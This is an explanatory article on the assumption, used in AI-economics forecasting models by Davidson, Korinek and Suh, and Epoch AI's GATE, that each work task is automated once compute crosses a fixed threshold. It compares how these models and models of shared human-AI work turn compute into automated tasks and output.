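# The assumption that each task is automated once compute crosses a task-specific threshold

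## What the assumption says

The threshold assumption is a simplification that several forecasters and economists use to model how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. They assign each work task a fixed amount of computing power. A person has to do the task until that much is available, after which AI can do it and, in most of the models, soon does. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a simulation on this assumption to estimate how quickly AI might go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, used it to study what happens to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform every task a human can. The research group Epoch AI used a version of it in *GATE* (2025), a model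 of the feedback between AI investment and economic growth.

Suppose that drafting a routine letter, such as a reminder to a tenant whose rent is late, has a threshold of 10²⁴ units of computing work (the number is invented). When the largest AI system took 10²² units to create, clerks write every reminder. They still do when the largest system takes 10²³ units, although AI may have taken over easier tasks by then. Once a developer creates a system using more than 10²⁴ units, AI can draft the letter. If there are enough computers to run the system at scale, AI drafts all the reminders and the clerks move to tasks with higher thresholds. This example leaves out much that an office manager would expect, such as clerks spending years correcting AI drafts, or landlords who keep paying clerks because their tenancy records are on paper.

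"Compute" is short for computing resources, and computing work is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. The modellers count effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In an illustration from Davidson, one FLOP with 2025 software may do the work of ten with 2020 software. With better algorithms, it therefore takes less physical compute to reach the letter's threshold, though the threshold in effective compute stays the same.

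Training compute is used to create an AI system, and runtime compute is used for each task the system performs. Davidson and *GATE* define their thresholds by training compute, but allow extra runtime compute to make up for part of a shortfall in training compute. Although Korinek and Suh define theirs by the compute a machine needs to execute the task, they cite the growth of training runs as a reason to expect the frontier of automation to advance.

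Runtime compute also limits how much of a task AI can take over. Davidson's full write-up, the *Takeoff speeds report*, uses email as an example. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI replaces them only when there is enough runtime compute to write more than a billion equally useful emails a day. In the simulation, this limit seldom matters, because by the time developers can train a capable system, they can usually run a great many copies of it.

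### Four claims in one

The history of the letter combines four claims. Any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Part of the assumption is that work divides into tasks that stay the same while technology changes. A task here is a unit of work within a job, and the modellers want these units to be very small. Korinek and Suh write of "unchanging atomistic tasks", far smaller than the entries in O*NET, a US database of occupations. O*NET lists teaching as a single task of an economist. Korinek and Suh break it into many tasks, including recalling theories, preparing slides, working out what a student is asking, grading problem sets and recognising students' facial expressions. The *Takeoff speeds report* also uses the lowest-level subtasks, because it then doesn't have to consider AI that performs only part of a task.

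The obvious difficulty with this claim is that new tasks keep appearing as jobs change. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, found that US employment grew by 17.5 percent between 1980 and 2007, and that occupations with new job titles accounted for about half of the increase by growing faster than occupations with none. Korinek and Suh reply that innovation only recombines old atomistic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, which consists of deciding what one wants from an AI, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI existed. The reply is partly right, but it treats combining the tasks as one more computation, and much of the skill in a job may lie in combining them.

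The assumption also implies that tasks can be ranked by the compute they need. If so, a single number describes how far automation has got, because AI that can write the rent reminder can also do every task that needs less compute. Tests of many AI systems on the same tasks provide evidence about this, since the order should be roughly the same for each system. Training studies also help, because they can show whether compute or something else limited progress on a task. If AI writes poor reminders because nobody has ever recorded which letters got the rent paid, a larger training run may not help, in which case the task has no clear place in the order.

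Under this assumption, each task passes from people to AI all at once, when compute crosses the task's threshold. There is no period in which AI gets a letter right four times in five, or in which a clerk and AI write it together. Evaluations of successive AI systems can show whether success at a task rises suddenly or gradually, and studies of reliability can show how often AI must succeed before people stop checking its work. Records of use can show whether people hand tasks over to AI or share them with it. These two patterns are usually called automation, in which AI does the whole task, and augmentation, in which a person does it with AI's help.

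How much such evidence proves depends on the size of the tasks. When a clerk corrects a machine's draft, a defender of the assumption can answer that AI has taken over drafting but not checking. If the tasks are small enough, almost any pattern of shared work can be described this way. But modellers cannot keep dividing tasks, because they also have to measure what each one is worth. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, measured by what people earned while doing it, and no statistical office records the hours that clerks spend choosing a salutation. The tasks have to be small enough to pass entirely from people to AI and large enough for their wages to be measured, and it is not obvious that any unit of work is both.

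The remaining claim is that deployment follows soon after. Davidson builds part of this claim into the threshold. In his sense, AI can "readily" perform a task when organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and changing their workflows, and could do both within a year if they made it a priority. The condition concerns what organisations could do, so AI may meet it years before any of them act. It also makes the threshold depend on the organisations as well as on the AI, and measuring compute doesn't capture that dependence. For example, if a landlord needs three years to get the tenancy records into usable form, AI cannot readily write the reminders, however good its prose.

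Evidence on deployment would come from adoption surveys and the histories of particular occupations. For economic output, the simulation goes further than the definition and assumes no lag between developing AI and using it. For this and similar reasons, the *Takeoff speeds report* describes its forecasts of what AI can do as more reliable than its forecasts of AI's effects.

### Where the assumption comes from

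Economists modelled automation task by task long before anyone measured AI in FLOP. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the approach to a 1961 paper by Champernowne. In these models, an economy's output comes from many tasks, and a worker can do each one, as can a machine once someone has invented it. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, used the idea in a theory of growth and found that producers adopt labour-saving inventions only in countries with high productivity, because workers cost less than machines where wages are low.

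Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose framework contains Zeira's model as a special case, kept that condition. Their model sets a threshold between tasks that machines can technically do and tasks they can't, and relative prices then determine whether firms use machines for the feasible ones. Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that they simplify by treating a job and a task as the same thing. They point out that a taxi driver also makes commitments to passengers and collects fees, and could still do both in a car that steers itself.

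Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* applied the same reasoning to computers. The model ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over machines. Computers do every job below a certain cutoff, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the cutoff rises and they take over more jobs, so there is no particular date in the model on which machine intelligence is invented.

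The change can still be quick. Machines would go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if the human advantage were three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, computer prices halved every two years, and output per person grew by 22 percent a year. Davidson says Hanson's model is perhaps the closest to his own treatment of automation.

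In the recent models, compute largely determines when a task is automated, as price did in the older ones. The *Takeoff speeds report* justifies the change with a rough calculation. At the prices of the time, computing power equal to a standard estimate for the human brain cost about $10 an hour, and prices were falling, so AI that could do a task would probably do it more cheaply than a person. The report adds that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case the date when automation becomes profitable matters more than the date when it becomes possible. This caveat is important for the letter and its neighbours.

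The picture behind the compute version predates all of these simulations. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) described human competence as a landscape slowly flooded by advancing computer performance. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. The abilities on the peaks are easy for people but hard for machines, a reversal now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, had reached the foothills by 1998, and at that rate would cover the peaks within another half century.

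Moravec, a roboticist, drew evidence for the link to hardware from thirty years of work on computer vision, in which a machine that ran one million instructions a second could track a white line and one a hundred times faster could follow a road. He argued that AI in general had stood still from 1960 to 1990 largely because the computers available to researchers hardly got faster. This is thin support for a rule about all work. The examples come mostly from seeing, reading, listening and playing chess, and Moravec himself noted that methods changed along with the machines, from hand-written programs to programs that learned.

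Davidson uses the flood to explain his model, in which the area of each patch of land represents the economic value of the task. The image reflects most of the assumption because the terrain is fixed, the water level is the same everywhere, and ground is either wet or dry.

### Why modellers use it

Forecasters can measure and extrapolate compute. Korinek and Suh cite an estimate that the compute used in leading AI systems had doubled roughly every six months over the previous decade. No comparable series exists for the share of human work that AI can do. The threshold assumption lets forecasters estimate that share from compute. *GATE* gives this as the assumption's merit, saying that it creates "a direct link" between advances in computing power and AI's economic impact.

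The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example of converting a gap in training compute into years. In the example, a weaker AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AGI would take 10³⁶. Spending on training grows at 30 percent a year, the compute a dollar buys at 40 percent, and the efficiency of algorithms at 40 percent. With continuous compounding, these rates add up to 110 percent a year, so effective compute rises a millionfold in about 13 years, which is the time from the weaker AI to AGI.

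World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so AI that could take over 20 percent of that work would be worth some $10 trillion a year. Historical records support the growth rates used in such a calculation, but there is much less evidence for the thresholds. The *Takeoff speeds report* ranks the distance between thresholds second only to the requirements for AGI itself among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

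None of these modellers presents the assumption as a description of how people work. The paper on *GATE* acknowledges that its tasks differ only in complexity, with no distinction between manual and cognitive work or between routine and non-routine work, that its list of tasks never changes, and that neglecting data could make its timelines too optimistic. It argues that a richer set of tasks would take a lot of computation and, without good measurements, would be highly speculative. Korinek and Suh allow that society may reserve some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers for people even when machines could do it. Davidson grants that the economy does not contain a literally fixed set of tasks, and says his simulation omits data, training environments, delays in deployment and the time that displaced workers need to move to other work, among other things.

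The assumption is false, but that matters less than the direction and size of the errors it introduces. Davidson used his judgement to correct for them. He expected automation to generally take about 30 percent longer to go from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks than it does in the simulation, but he also raised the probability that this takes less than a year.

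## How three models turn compute into automated tasks

Korinek and Suh, Davidson, and *GATE* treat any single task in nearly the same way. They differ in how they distribute compute thresholds across tasks, which determines how quickly the automated share of work rises as compute grows.

Korinek and Suh write the rule for a single task in its simplest form. They give each task a number i for its complexity, which they prefer to interpret as the compute a machine needs to do it. An automation index, I, marks how far machines have got. If firms devote capital k(i) and labour ℓ(i) to a task, the amount of it they produce, y(i), is:

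y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i), when i is below I

y(i) = ℓ(i), when i is at or above I

The plus sign means that below I, a unit of capital replaces a unit of labour exactly. Whatever the value of I, the model can't represent a machine that writes rent reminders a clerk has to correct. *GATE* has the same pair of equations, with "digital workers" in place of capital. A digital worker is enough AI to do as much of a task as one person.

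Even under this rule, firms may not automate a task as soon as machines can do it. In Korinek and Suh's model, they automate immediately while labour is scarce, because wages are then higher than the return on capital. If the set of tasks machines can do grows too fast for investment to keep up, there isn't enough capital to automate them all. Wages fall until they equal the return on capital, and people keep doing some of those tasks. With equal amounts of capital and labour, wages reach this level once machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, they reach it once machines can do ten elevenths.

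### Bounded and unbounded tasks

Korinek and Suh assume that tasks with complexity below a threshold I are automated, and that I grows at a constant rate, in line with regularities such as Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years. The forecast share of automated tasks therefore depends on how complexity varies across tasks. Nobody has measured this, so Korinek and Suh compare two possibilities.

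In the unbounded case, human tasks can be arbitrarily complex. The share of tasks left to people is I raised to the power −λ, where λ sets how quickly that share falls as I grows. If λ were 0.3, each tenfold increase in I would halve the share, from 40 percent to 20, then 10, then 5, without ever reaching zero. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, the share shrinks by 1 percent a year, so it halves about every 70 years.

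In the bounded case, the human brain's finite computing capacity limits how complex a task people can do. With the settings Korinek and Suh use, the automated share is log I divided by log I_max, where I_max is the complexity of the hardest task people can do. Each tenfold increase in I adds the same number of percentage points until the share reaches 100 percent.

They chose I_max so that this happens after 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, the ends of a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The arrival date is therefore an input, and the thresholds follow from it. Another scenario combines the two cases, so that AI automates a large block of work quickly but leaves an endless tail of harder tasks.

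### Davidson's curve and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson needed numerical thresholds to forecast the timing. Davidson's best guess is that AI could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³² effective FLOP, and all of them after a run of 10³⁶. Effective FLOP are measured as the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. The ratio between the two requirements, called the effective FLOP gap, is therefore 10,000, or four orders of magnitude.

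The upper figure builds on biological anchors, a framework in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and evolution. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the simulation's mathematics, describes the simulation as combining that framework with macroeconomic models of automation.

The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude is indirect. Davidson thought that a system with 300 times the effective compute of the best one at the time, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, still couldn't readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, so the gap should be less than nine orders of magnitude. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as the one for GPT-2. Davidson guessed that AI might need two improvements of that size to cross the gap, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

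Data on brain size and IQ suggest a smaller gap. Extrapolated "heroically", they imply that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 IQ points. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. The gap could exceed five orders of magnitude if the hardest tasks require training on examples that each take months of work, while examples that take seconds are enough for the easier tasks. Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

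Another argument for a small gap is that firms may find it hard to hand over part of a job. AI might then have to be almost capable of the whole job before it is useful to them, which would raise the lower threshold and narrow the gap. This has little to do with compute, and an office could widen the gap again by reorganising its jobs, without any change in the AI.

Davidson expected human investment alone to raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross. The best-guess simulation gives about five years, because AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms as it takes over more tasks.

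The best guess fixes only two points on the curve. The public code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the program that runs Davidson's simulation, calculates the rest with a formula. It defines "unit" as the seventh root of the gap (about 3.7 when the gap is 10,000), then divides the requirement for full automation, called "top", by powers of this unit.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Requirement in the code | Effective FLOP at the best guess |
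|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | top | 10³⁶ |
| 50 percent | top ÷ unit⁴ | 5.2 × 10³³ |
| 20 percent | top ÷ unit⁷ | 10³² |
| 10 percent | top ÷ unit^8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5 percent | top ÷ unit^9.5 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 0 percent | top ÷ unit^10.5 | 10³⁰ |

The code connects these points with straight lines, with compute on a log scale. The curve gets steeper as it rises. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 percentage points at the bottom and about 22 at the top.

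None of the evidence about the gap supports these particular exponents, and part of the curve conflicts with Davidson's own view. In the full write-up, Davidson expected the distance from about 1 to 20 percent to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20 to 100 percent, but the code makes it less than half as large.

The formula also links the compute requirements of tasks that may be unrelated. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than the best guess, but still thinks 20 percent of tasks need 10³². The gap widens to seven orders of magnitude, and the unit rises to 10. The requirement for 6 percent of tasks then falls from about 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹. So raising the estimate for the hardest tasks lowers the estimate for the easiest ones, purely because of the formula. This matters because Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's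 potential, and spend much more on it, once it can readily automate 6 percent of tasks.

### GATE's straight line

*GATE* uses a simpler curve. The share of tasks that AI can automate, f, stays at a starting value f₀ until effective compute C reaches a level C₀. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, until it reaches 100 percent at a level T:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

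With base-10 logarithms, the last bracket is the gap in orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude of compute automates an equal share of the remaining work, as in the bounded case of Korinek and Suh. This gap starts at the first newly automated task, while Davidson's starts at the 20 percent mark. Davidson's best-guess curve spans six orders of magnitude when measured from zero, and *GATE*'s default settings also give a gap of about six.

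Those defaults put full automation at about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, again following Cotra. The *GATE* paper says there is only "weak evidence" for the gap. Under its default, AI would begin to automate further tasks after roughly another decade of compute growth at recent rates. This choice rests partly on forecasts of AI capabilities.

The starting level of automation also differs between the models, though their percentages are not on a common scale. *GATE* starts with 10 percent of tasks automated, a figure inferred from computing's share of world output and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of changes in the task content of production. Davidson put the share that AI could readily automate in 2023 below 1 percent, because the market for AI was so small. Korinek and Suh start at 61 percent, because their capital includes every kind of machine and they wanted labour to receive 66 percent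 of income.

*GATE* and Davidson's model can give different levels of automation for the same compute, even when their curves start and end at the same points. Suppose full automation requires 10³⁶ effective FLOP in both models. *GATE* has a starting share of zero and a gap of six orders of magnitude, while Davidson's gap is four orders of magnitude, measured from the 20 percent mark. Both curves then run from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶. At 10³³, halfway along in orders of magnitude, *GATE* gives 50 percent. Davidson's curve reaches 20 percent at 10³² and 50 percent at about 10^33.7, so interpolating between them gives 20 + 30 × (1 ÷ 1.71), or about 38 percent, at 10³³.

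| Effective FLOP | *GATE*, percent of tasks | Davidson, percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| 10³¹ | 17 | 9 |
| 10³² | 33 | 20 |
| 10³³ | 50 | 38 |
| 10³⁴ | 67 | 56 |
| 10³⁵ | 83 | 78 |
| 10³⁶ | 100 | 100 |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody fitted either curve to a record of tasks that AI had taken over. The example also treats an effective FLOP as the same unit in both models, though Davidson defines it relative to 2020 algorithms and *GATE* relative to 2025 software. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year, roughly the rate that the *GATE* paper reports, one 2025 unit equals about 32 of the 2020 units. Correcting for this would move one curve by 1.5 orders of magnitude relative to the other. On the *GATE* line, a shift of that size changes the result by 25 percentage points, about twice the largest difference between the models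 in the table.

### Trading training compute for runtime compute

In both forecasting models, a task's threshold depends on runtime compute rather than being a single number. A system can use extra runtime compute to, for example, produce many answers and pick the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

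*GATE* turns this into a price. Let θ be the training compute at which AI can do a task at the lowest running cost, D the compute of the largest training run so far, and B that lowest running cost. The runtime compute needed to match one human worker for a year, R, is:

R = B × (θ ÷ D)^m, when D is below θ

R = B, when D is at or above θ

The default for m is 2, so if the rent reminder has a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a system trained with a tenth of that needs 100 times the minimum runtime compute to draft it. The default limit on this multiplier is 100,000, which is enough to make up for training compute about 316 times below the threshold. A system trained with less than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP therefore can't draft the reminder, however much runtime compute it uses.

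B rises steeply with complexity. By default, it is 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task, loosely based on the compute needed to recognise printed characters. It is 10²⁴ for the hardest, based on an estimate for the human brain with an allowance for the brain's efficiency.

In the worked example, a training run of 10³³ FLOP lets AI do half of all tasks with the least runtime compute and about 92 percent with the most. At that upper limit, matching a single worker would take nearly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, more than the entire stock of runtime compute with which *GATE* begins in 2025. The model's imaginary planner, who divides compute among its possible uses, would use this much only where the gain in output justified it.

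A task in *GATE* thus has two relevant dates. On the first, AI becomes able to do the task as well as a person, though perhaps at a very high price. On the second, when the largest training run is about 316 times bigger, the price stops falling. Between these dates, only the price changes, so use of AI for the task can grow gradually.

Under Davidson's best-guess assumptions, the world could have enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of AGI by the time anyone trained it. Using some of that compute to make up for weaker training might lower the training requirement for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. This tradeoff brings the forecast date forward by about five years.

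### Abrupt steps in a smooth total

The smooth curves in the table describe tasks that AI takes on one at a time. *GATE* represents the whole range of tasks by 20 points when it assigns digital workers. In the worked example, each point stands for about 5 percent of tasks, and neighbouring thresholds are 0.3 orders of magnitude apart, which is a factor of two. If extra runtime compute is ignored, each doubling of effective compute fully automates one more group of tasks and has no effect on groups with higher thresholds.

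A graph of the automated share would rise in 20 steps, one for each group of tasks. With a thousand groups the steps would be too small to see, and with a continuous range of tasks the graph would be an unbroken line. But for a clerk whose work falls in one of the groups, AI would still go from useless to fully competent when compute crossed that group's threshold.

A smooth rise in the total would therefore not be evidence for or against abrupt steps. The total could follow the same line if AI improved a little at every task with each doubling of compute, so that at the halfway point it did half of each task and finished none. Telling the two possibilities apart requires evidence about individual tasks.

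### What a step does to output

The models treat tasks as complements, meaning more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A letting agency that can send unlimited rent reminders still needs someone to show the flats. Tasks that AI can't do therefore become bottlenecks, and the strength of these bottlenecks determines how much the economy gains when AI automates the other tasks.

Davidson considers the case where AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, which then has twice as many workers per task. If AI at least matches the former output on the tasks it has taken over, total output doubles. AI can then do far more work on its tasks than people did, because there can be many more copies of it than there were workers. Under Davidson's best guess for how strongly the unautomated tasks limit output, an unlimited supply of AI would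 raise output by a further factor of four. Automating half of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8.

If the automated share is x, the lower figure is 1 ÷ (1 − x) and the upper figure is 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. The exponent of 3 comes from the assumed strength of the bottleneck, for which Davidson had only "weakly-relevant empirical evidence". A stronger bottleneck would bring the exponent closer to 1. The default in *GATE* implies an exponent of about 2.5, and the simulations by Korinek and Suh imply 2. If half of tasks are automated, the upper figure is therefore about 6 using *GATE*'s exponent and 4 using Korinek and Suh's, rather than 8. These figures don't yet account for other inputs, such as buildings.

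In these formulas, late steps in automation raise output much more than early ones. Going from zero to 5 percent of tasks raises output by between 5 and 17 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent multiplies output by between two and eight, because it halves the remaining work that limits output. An error in the thresholds of the hardest tasks therefore distorts a forecast of output far more than an equal error among the easy ones, and the hardest tasks are the furthest from anything AI has done.

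Other inputs limit these gains. The range of 2 to 8 comes from a simplified calculation that leaves out capital, such as machines and buildings. In the full simulation, capital performs a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that automating all cognitive work with unlimited AI would multiply output by about 6 if the economy added no capital. The full simulation therefore can't reach the simplified calculation's 8 until the economy has built more capital, even if every cognitive task is automated.

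In Korinek and Suh's model, the effect of full automation on output similarly depends on the ratio of capital to labour. Output only doubles if the economy has equal amounts of both, but rises elevenfold if it has ten times as much capital as labour.

The gain in output also depends on whether displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. *GATE* offers two extremes, in which they move at once or never work again. With physical capital held constant and an unlimited supply of AI, its default settings imply that automating half of tasks roughly triples output if workers move and doubles it if they don't.

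### What the modellers say they leave out

Besides omitting data, *GATE* uses a single measure of effective compute, which it acknowledges overlooks the difference between performing existing abilities with less compute and creating new ones. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to draft letters counts as progress towards every other task, even if it helps with none of them. *GATE* also cites research finding that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips would not remove that limit, and a single measure of compute can't represent it.

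One limitation Davidson lists is that the simulation assumes AI improves continuously as inputs grow. He gives about a 6 percent chance to a large jump around the human level. The simulation also doesn't model why companies and governments invest in AI, and instead relies on what Davidson calls "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after the world recognizes AI's potential.

Korinek and Suh assume that the automation index grows independently of the economy, so neither profits nor AI research can speed it up. Their basic model also leaves out inputs that investment can't increase, such as land and minerals. In that model's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever. In an extension where a tenth of income goes to these inputs, wages in the same scenario peak after about 10 years, although there are always tasks that only people can do.

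*GATE* leaves out technological progress outside AI and regulations that reserve work for lawyers or judges. It also has no competing companies, because a single planner makes every investment decision for the good of the average household. In a guide to the online version, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own views. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns and calls the numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

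The *GATE* paper also acknowledges that economic incentives in the model can affect when AI takes over tasks, but never the order. The model uses a single constant to describe how human and AI labour complement each other, though the authors expect the real patterns to be "much richer" and to change over time.

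## Economic theory: tasks that are shared, not handed over

In the models described so far, either people do a task or AI does. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the same rule. Other economists allow a third arrangement, in which a person does the task with AI's help. A task can stay shared in this way for years or permanently.

Suppose a clerk at a letting agency takes 60 minutes to write a report on the condition of a flat after a tenant leaves. AI can now draft the report from notes and photographs. The clerk spends 20 minutes checking each draft and rewrites one in ten from scratch. The average time per report is then:

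20 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 minutes

The agency saves 57 percent of the clerk's time, but the clerk still handles every report, so the task has not been handed over to AI. With these invented numbers, AI saves time as long as the clerk rewrites fewer than two thirds of the drafts, so it is worth using long before it is reliable. Later improvements save less time. Reducing rewrites from one draft in ten to one in a hundred only lowers the average time per report from 26 minutes to 20.6. The clerk spends 20 of those minutes checking the draft, and the agency saves them when it trusts AI enough to stop checking.

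Sharing a task also limits output. In a threshold model, once AI can write the reports, the agency can produce as many as its computing power allows. But if clerks have to check the reports, each clerk can produce only about 2.3 times as many as before, however many copies of the AI the agency runs.

### Models with a shared mode

Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, model the whole Australian economy, with 45 industries and 97 occupations. Firms do each task in the cheapest of three ways: with labour alone, with labour and AI services, or with equipment and AI services but no labour. AI's productivity in each of the last two ways varies randomly from task to task. These two productivities are correlated, because a task that suits AI assistance often suits full automation.

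In the main simulation, which describes the economy roughly two decades ahead, people do 46.7 percent of their original tasks with AI's help, and AI takes over another 9.1 percent. These shares depend heavily on the inputs. Lennox and Dixon based the productivity gains on scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which rated each occupation's potential for augmentation and for automation separately. A stronger correlation between the two modes raises the share of tasks that are augmented and lowers the share that are automated.

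The model is therefore weak evidence about how much work people will share with AI, but it shows that an economy-wide model can include sharing. It also keeps part of the threshold assumption, since each task is done in one mode at a time. A task can have two switching points, one where AI starts to help and one where the person stops taking part, and they may be far apart.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, distinguish three ways in which AI can change a task. The amount of a task that a worker produces, y, is:

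y = ℓ × γ × f(h, r), if only people can do the task

y = ℓ × γ × f(h, r) + φ × k, if machines can also do it

Here ℓ is the worker's time, γ is how productive human labour is at the task, and f measures how well the worker's skills, h, match the skills the task requires, r. The machines' contribution is the amount of capital, k, multiplied by its productivity, φ. Augmentation raises γ, so every clerk writes reports faster. Simplification lowers r, so a new clerk can write a report that used to require years of experience. Automation moves the task from the first equation to the second.

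Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the work histories of Americans in a long-running survey, and used language models to rate how AI could affect each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent, mostly because of augmentation and automation. The ratio of wages near the top to wages near the bottom falls by 24 percent, mainly because of simplification, which is absent from a model where AI can only replace people at a task.

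In this model, machines still take over automated tasks completely, because Althoff and Reichardt assume that capital is cheaper than labour for every task machines can do. The gradual changes all happen in the tasks that people keep.

The way people and AI work together may also change as AI improves. In a review of *GATE* published by Epoch AI, the reviewer praised the model but saw a significant limitation in its fixed measure of how human and AI labour complement each other. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. The reviewer thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if this measure could change.

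### Why full automation can cost too much

Firms may also share a task with AI because making AI accurate enough to work alone costs more than it saves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates when this happens in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It builds on a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues that examined which vision tasks are cost-effective to automate.

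Li and colleagues treat a task as a set of classifications, such as deciding whether a bag contains a suspicious object. They measure its complexity by its entropy, the amount of uncertainty that someone has to remove to reach the answer. If there are n equally likely answers, the entropy is the natural logarithm of n, which is 0.7 for two answers and 6.2 for 500. The share of human work that AI saves, r, is:

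r = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the uncertainty left after AI answers, and H_req is the uncertainty left after a person does the task to the usual standard. When AI matches that standard, r reaches 1 and the person is no longer needed.

The formula assumes that human working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person removes. Li and colleagues support this with psychological experiments in which people took longer to react when a choice had higher entropy. Reaction times are weak evidence about an hour of skilled work. The formula also assumes that the person starts exactly where AI stopped, so it leaves out checking time, such as the clerk's 20 minutes.

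To estimate the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues trained an image model further on new classification tasks, varying the number of possible answers, the amount of data, the size of the model and the length of training. The model's error followed a scaling law, meaning it varied with these inputs in a regular way. Too small a model, too little data and too little training each contribute part of the error, and each part shrinks more and more slowly as the corresponding input grows.

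For a task with 500 possible answers, their estimates imply that halving the part of the error due to model size takes a model about seven times as large. Halving it again takes another sevenfold increase, but removes only half as much error and so saves only half as much labour. The last gains in accuracy are therefore the most expensive. A firm minimises its costs by stopping when the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves, and people do the rest of the task.

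The same estimates show that compute can replace labour gradually within a single task. Li and colleagues compared a small system with a medium one that used 100 times as much training compute and four times as much data. On a task with two possible answers, the share of labour saved rose from 80 to 91 percent. With 500 possible answers, it rose from 35 to 75 percent. Under the threshold assumption, the share for each task would have jumped from zero to 100 percent at a single level of compute.

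To apply the model to the US economy, they used 420 vision tasks from O\*NET, a survey of 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes at them, and estimates of each task's complexity from the language model GPT-4o. The results depend on how many firms can share the cost of a system:

| Who shares one AI system | Pay saved by partial automation | Pay saved by full automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
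| One firm | 8.4 percent | 2.4 percent | 10.8 percent |
| The whole economy | 3.8 percent | 95.8 percent | 99.6 percent |

The percentages are shares of what employers pay for the parts of jobs that computer vision could technically do. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their calibration supports this when each firm builds its own system, but when the whole economy shares one, full automation is almost always cheapest. They add that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" at reasonable levels of complexity. In their model, people and AI share tasks mainly because accuracy is expensive, and someone who assumes compute thresholds can expect that reason to weaken as AI gets cheaper.

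Language models seem closer to the shared case. Li and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell access to their models at a known price per use. But each firm that buys access may still have to pay to adapt the model to its own records and procedures, so the table's second row probably overstates full automation.

A task's complexity also matters when firms share the cost of an AI system. If the firms in each industry share a system, AI takes over nearly all the vision work of airport security screeners, who usually choose among fewer than ten categories. Zoologists spend about 13 percent of their time on two vision tasks, each with more than 250 categories. AI saves less than half of that time and doesn't fully automate either task.

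### Dividing the work more finely

Threshold modellers can reply that drafting and checking the clerk's report are separate tasks, and that AI has taken over only the drafting. As AI improves, more of these small tasks cross their thresholds, and the clerk's hours fall in many small steps that look like a gradual decline.

This reply works when a firm can separate the parts. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model jobs as bundles of tasks. They sorted about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET into 38 categories and estimated that only 2 percent of occupations spend more than half their time on one category. When AI takes over a task in their model, workers spend the time they save on the rest of the job. Freund and Mann compare this to weavers who kept working after the power loom arrived, but spent more time fixing mechanical problems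 and coordinating work across several looms. A job can therefore change gradually even if AI takes over each task in a single step.

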